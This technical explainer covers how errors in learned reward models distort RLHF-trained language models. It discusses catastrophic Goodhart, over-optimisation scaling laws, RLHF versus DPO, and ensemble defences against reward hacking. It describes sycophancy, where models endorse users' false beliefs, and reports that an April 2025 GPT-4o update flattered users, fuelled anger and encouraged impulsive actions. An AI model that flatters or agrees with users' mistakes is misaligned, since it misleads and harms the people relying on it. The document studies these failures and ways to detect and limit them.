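The penalty protects well against errors that are small everywhere. If no error exceeds 0.2 in either direction, the odds between any two responses are wrong by a factor of at most exp(0.4/λ). This bound is about 1.5 at λ = 1 but about 55 at λ = 0.1.

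The KL penalty also protects against some large errors, provided they are unrelated to quality. Suppose the error e is statistically independent of the true reward among the reference policy's responses, and the average of exp(e/λ) is finite. The factor exp(e/λ) then has the same average effect on good and bad responses, so the trained policy has the same average true reward as the ideal policy. The error only moves the policy further from the reference. For example, if the true reward and the error both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, training at λ = 1 raises the average true reward by 1 and the average learned reward by 2. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1, compared with 0.5 for the ideal policy.

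Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection depends on how likely extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

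Such a policy gives extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² when t is large. The table shows how far the policy moves from the reference policy when it raises the average learned reward by at least 10.

| Responses the policy favours | Share before | Share after | KL divergence |
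|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward above 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Learned reward above 100,000 | 0.00000001% | 0.01% | 0.001 |

With a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 50. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because at least 99% of the policy's behaviour stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The penalised objective then has no maximum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward would prevent the problem.

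The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although scores for random token strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence scored only 1.9 above the chat model's average, and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02.

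This is reassuring about heavy tails but not about the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. In the example with the bad answer, no score exceeds 11, so the tails are harmless, but the policy still fails because the large error falls on that answer.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons without noise, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them.

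They optimised each small reward model in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in "true" reward followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, yet its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

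The KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They also note that normally distributed error that is independent of the true reward would never make the true reward fall, so the decline must have another cause.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

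The experiments in this 2024 paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, which Gao and colleagues could not describe as cleanly. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

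σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The limit from K holds because raising the average of a normal variable by g costs a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²). The limit from M holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. At best the policy picks the best of those, and the highest of n normal draws grows only like σ√(2 log n).

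With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.6 does not raise this limit. With a million, the threshold is 14.5, and the largest possible gain rises from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A thousand times more data therefore allows at most 38% more improvement. The formula describes the best possible use of the data, so it explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses.

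Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. This close fit is somewhat surprising because the theory does not account for how real reward models generalise between similar responses. A model supplied the "true" preferences in all these experiments, so the results do not cover errors that human annotators share.

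### From a biased choice to a sycophantic model

One such error is sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from annotators' choices to the trained policy.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". Some responses agree and others correct the mistake. Shapira and colleagues call a pair with one response of each kind a mixed pair. Their bias statistic, B, is the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response, averaged over mixed pairs. If annotators choose it 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

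If the Bradley–Terry model holds, B equals the learned reward gap, which is the average learned reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. If it doesn't hold, the gap is still at least

B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With B = 0.41 and δ = 0.2, an average error of less than 6 percentage points guarantees that the learned reward favours agreement.

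The effect on the policy follows from an exact formula. Let A be 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one. Training changes the probability of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(r̂/λ)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is over the reference policy's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r̂/λ). When λ is large, the change is approximately p(1 − p) × gap/λ, where p is the reference policy's probability of agreeing. A model that never makes the mistake in the first place (p = 0) therefore cannot drift towards it.

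Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and the learned gap is 0.41 between every agreeing and every correcting response.

| λ | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

When 60% of annotators prefer agreement, the trained model can thus agree 94% of the time. If the true reward of a correction is higher by 2, the ideal policy would agree only 3% of the time at λ = 1. The error of 2.41 in the learned reward gap multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2.41), or about 11, which raises the agreement rate to the 27% in the table.

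The direction of the drift can depend on λ. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are plausible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while 10% are absurd and win only 0.5% of the time. The absurd responses pull the average reward gap down to −0.16, so very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. But at λ = 1, agreement becomes more common because the policy drops the absurd responses and favours the plausible ones.

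Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models on prompts in which the user either attached an opinion to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's answer by asking, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, which the reward models then scored. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

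They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. As N increased in best-of-N sampling, answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. They had measured the gaps on responses from a different language model, so the result does not come from reusing the same answers. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

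The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the drift. The two instructions may also have changed the answers' tone, confidence or length, which the researchers did not fully control for. Some prompts, such as one about the model's favourite colour, had no false belief to correct. The evidence for the direction is stronger because the theory predicted opposite changes for two sets of prompts, and both occurred.

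As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the learned reward of agreeing responses to prompts with a false belief. The penalty is

λ log(m₁/m₀)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r̂/λ) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting responses. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this produces the one closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.41 and agreement stays at 20%.

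The correction therefore prevents an increase but does not reduce the original 20%. It also requires a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

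### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A small change in weights can make the combined reward favour sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores correcting the user 0.5 higher than agreeing, while the ratings reward scores agreeing 1 higher. If the ratings reward is added with a weight of 0.3, correcting still scores 0.2 higher overall.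 With a weight of 0.6, agreeing scores 0.1 higher, and further optimisation pushes the model towards agreeing.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version also liked it, but that test could hardly expose an error that came from rewarding what users like. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results.

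The case fits Shapira and colleagues' theory but does not prove it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the response, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, but nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

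OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it announced changes to training and system prompts and acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

The calculations so far assume that training reaches the best policy for the learned reward. In practice, training runs for a limited number of steps, and its speed depends on the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the starting policy usually writes. Small changes to the policy then barely raise its expected reward, whether or not the reward model ranks the responses correctly.

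Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and compare two reward models:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

If the policy starts by giving A and B half the time each and almost never gives C, the reward gap between A and B determines how fast it improves. Reward model 1 has a gap of 0.1, and reward model 2 has a gap of 2. In basic policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of responses that score above average, the log-odds of A over B initially grow 20 times as fast with reward model 2, even though it is less accurate. Its error on C does little harm because the policy almost never gives C.

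For a policy that starts by giving B half the time and C the other half, reward model 1 is clearly better, since reward model 2 would push the policy towards C. So no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This may help explain why benchmark scores hardly distinguish among decent reward models when developers use them for reinforcement learning, as an earlier section described. If a reward model's scores are all too close together, rescaling them can speed up training, but the right scale may differ from prompt to prompt.

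### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

With unlimited comparisons and sufficiently flexible models, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) lead to the same policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy, or both. The two models can differ in size, as in InstructGPT, where the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the largest policy had 175 billion.

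Suppose λ is 1 and the reference policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −10. B and C might be the same advice, except that C contains a dangerous mistake. Suppose also that a limited model cannot distinguish B from C. A limited reward model then has to give them the same score, and a limited policy has to keep giving B four times as often as C.

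| Which model is limited | True reward after RLHF | True reward after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The policy | −0.28 | −0.70 |
| The reward model | −0.70 | 0.69 |
| Both | −0.70 | −0.70 |

DPO's average reward of −0.70 is worse than the −0.6 of the untrained reference policy. When only the policy is limited, RLHF still learns all three rewards correctly. B and C together average −1.2, so RLHF's policy shifts towards A and gives it 77% of the time. DPO has to fit annotators' choices with a single gap between A and the other two answers. Annotators choose A over B 27% of the time and A over C almost always, which averages 42% when weighted by how often B and C occur. Because averaging choice probabilities understates how bad C is, this figure is below 50% and DPO makes A less likely.

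RLHF makes the same mistake when only the reward model is limited. DPO has no separate reward model, so its policy can learn to avoid C.

Shi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. RLHF finds the best available policy if only the policy is limited, DPO finds it if only the reward model is limited, and the two methods do equally well if the reward model and the policy have the same limits. If those limits differ, either method can do better. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy, can outperform both methods when the reward model and the policy have the same limits, but it does not always make up for a limited policy. In the example, new comparisons would not help, because the policy would still give B and C in the same ratio.

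The methods can also differ in how much data they need. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward for the first of two tokens. A reward model can learn this reward from on the order of k log d comparisons, while DPO needs on the order of d. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, that is about 92 comparisons for the reward model and 10,000 for DPO, ignoring constant factors. DPO needs more because its policy's choice of first token has to account for the likely second token, which mixes the simple reward with the reference policy's token probabilities.

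In experiments with GPT-2 Large, the results for a single limited model matched the theory, and separate reward models learned better than DPO when there were few comparisons. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, so these experiments are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for choosing a method today.

### Which errors can developers detect?

One common defence is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Developers can use the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one pessimistic score,

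−λ log(average of exp(−r̂ᵢ/λ)),

where r̂ᵢ is the score from model i. As λ grows, this approaches the average, and as λ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals their mean minus their variance divided by 2λ. (Hahami and colleagues use the KL weight λ here for simplicity, but developers could choose the degree of pessimism separately.)

The bad answer from earlier has a reference probability of 0.1%. Suppose five reward models each score it at either 0 or 11, and all five correctly score the ordinary answer at 1. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the bad answer at λ = 1.

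| Models that score the bad answer at 11 | Using the average | Using the pessimistic score | Using the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 4 of 5 | 71% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 5 of 5 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Pessimism works as long as at least one of the five models avoids the mistake, but every method fails if they all share it. The variance penalty can also lower a score too far. When one of the five scores is wrong, the penalty gives the bad answer −9.9, which is lower than any model's score.

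Hahami and colleagues cite experiments in which pessimistic ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but also findings that an ensemble's members can share failures. Random differences in training make the members disagree mainly where the data don't determine the reward. If annotators consistently prefer responses that agree with them, more data strengthens that preference in every reward model.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also discounts rewards when annotators disagree. This reduced exploitation of reward errors by up to 93.6% in simulations with artificial annotators. But Singha explicitly assumes that the average size of the error is limited by how much the models and the annotators disagree. A bias they all share violates this assumption because it produces an error without disagreement. Discounting can also penalise good answers,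 as in the Pell Grant example, where annotators disagree about the information because only some students need it.

New labels can reveal some errors that ensembles miss. In the example, the bad answer rarely appears in the original comparisons but makes up 96% of the trained policy's responses. Annotators who compare those responses will see it often, and if they recognise it as bad, the next reward model will give it a lower score, even if all five earlier reward models had scored it 11. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model's quality depends on its errors on pairs of responses from the policy trained on it. In the example, the mean squared error on reward differences is 10 for these pairs, compared with 0.24 for pairs from the reference policy.

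But new labels from the same annotators repeat the annotators' mistakes. If 60% of them still prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, each new round of labels will have the same bias. The thumbs ratings for GPT-4o were also fresh labels, and OpenAI thinks they probably made the model more sycophantic.

| Source of error | Do reward models disagree? | Do fresh labels from the same annotators help? |
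|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Usually | Yes |
| Kinds of response missing from the data | Only if the models generalise differently | Yes, once the policy produces such responses |
| Information that no reward model receives | Not reliably | No |
| A bias or blind spot that annotators share | Not reliably | No |

For the last two kinds of error, developers need information from a source outside the comparison process, such as a factual check or a judge who can see what the annotators missed. A larger λ limits the damage from any error, even an undetected one. In the muscle example, the bias raises agreement only from 20% to 21% at λ = 5. But a correct reward gap of the same size would change the model just as little.
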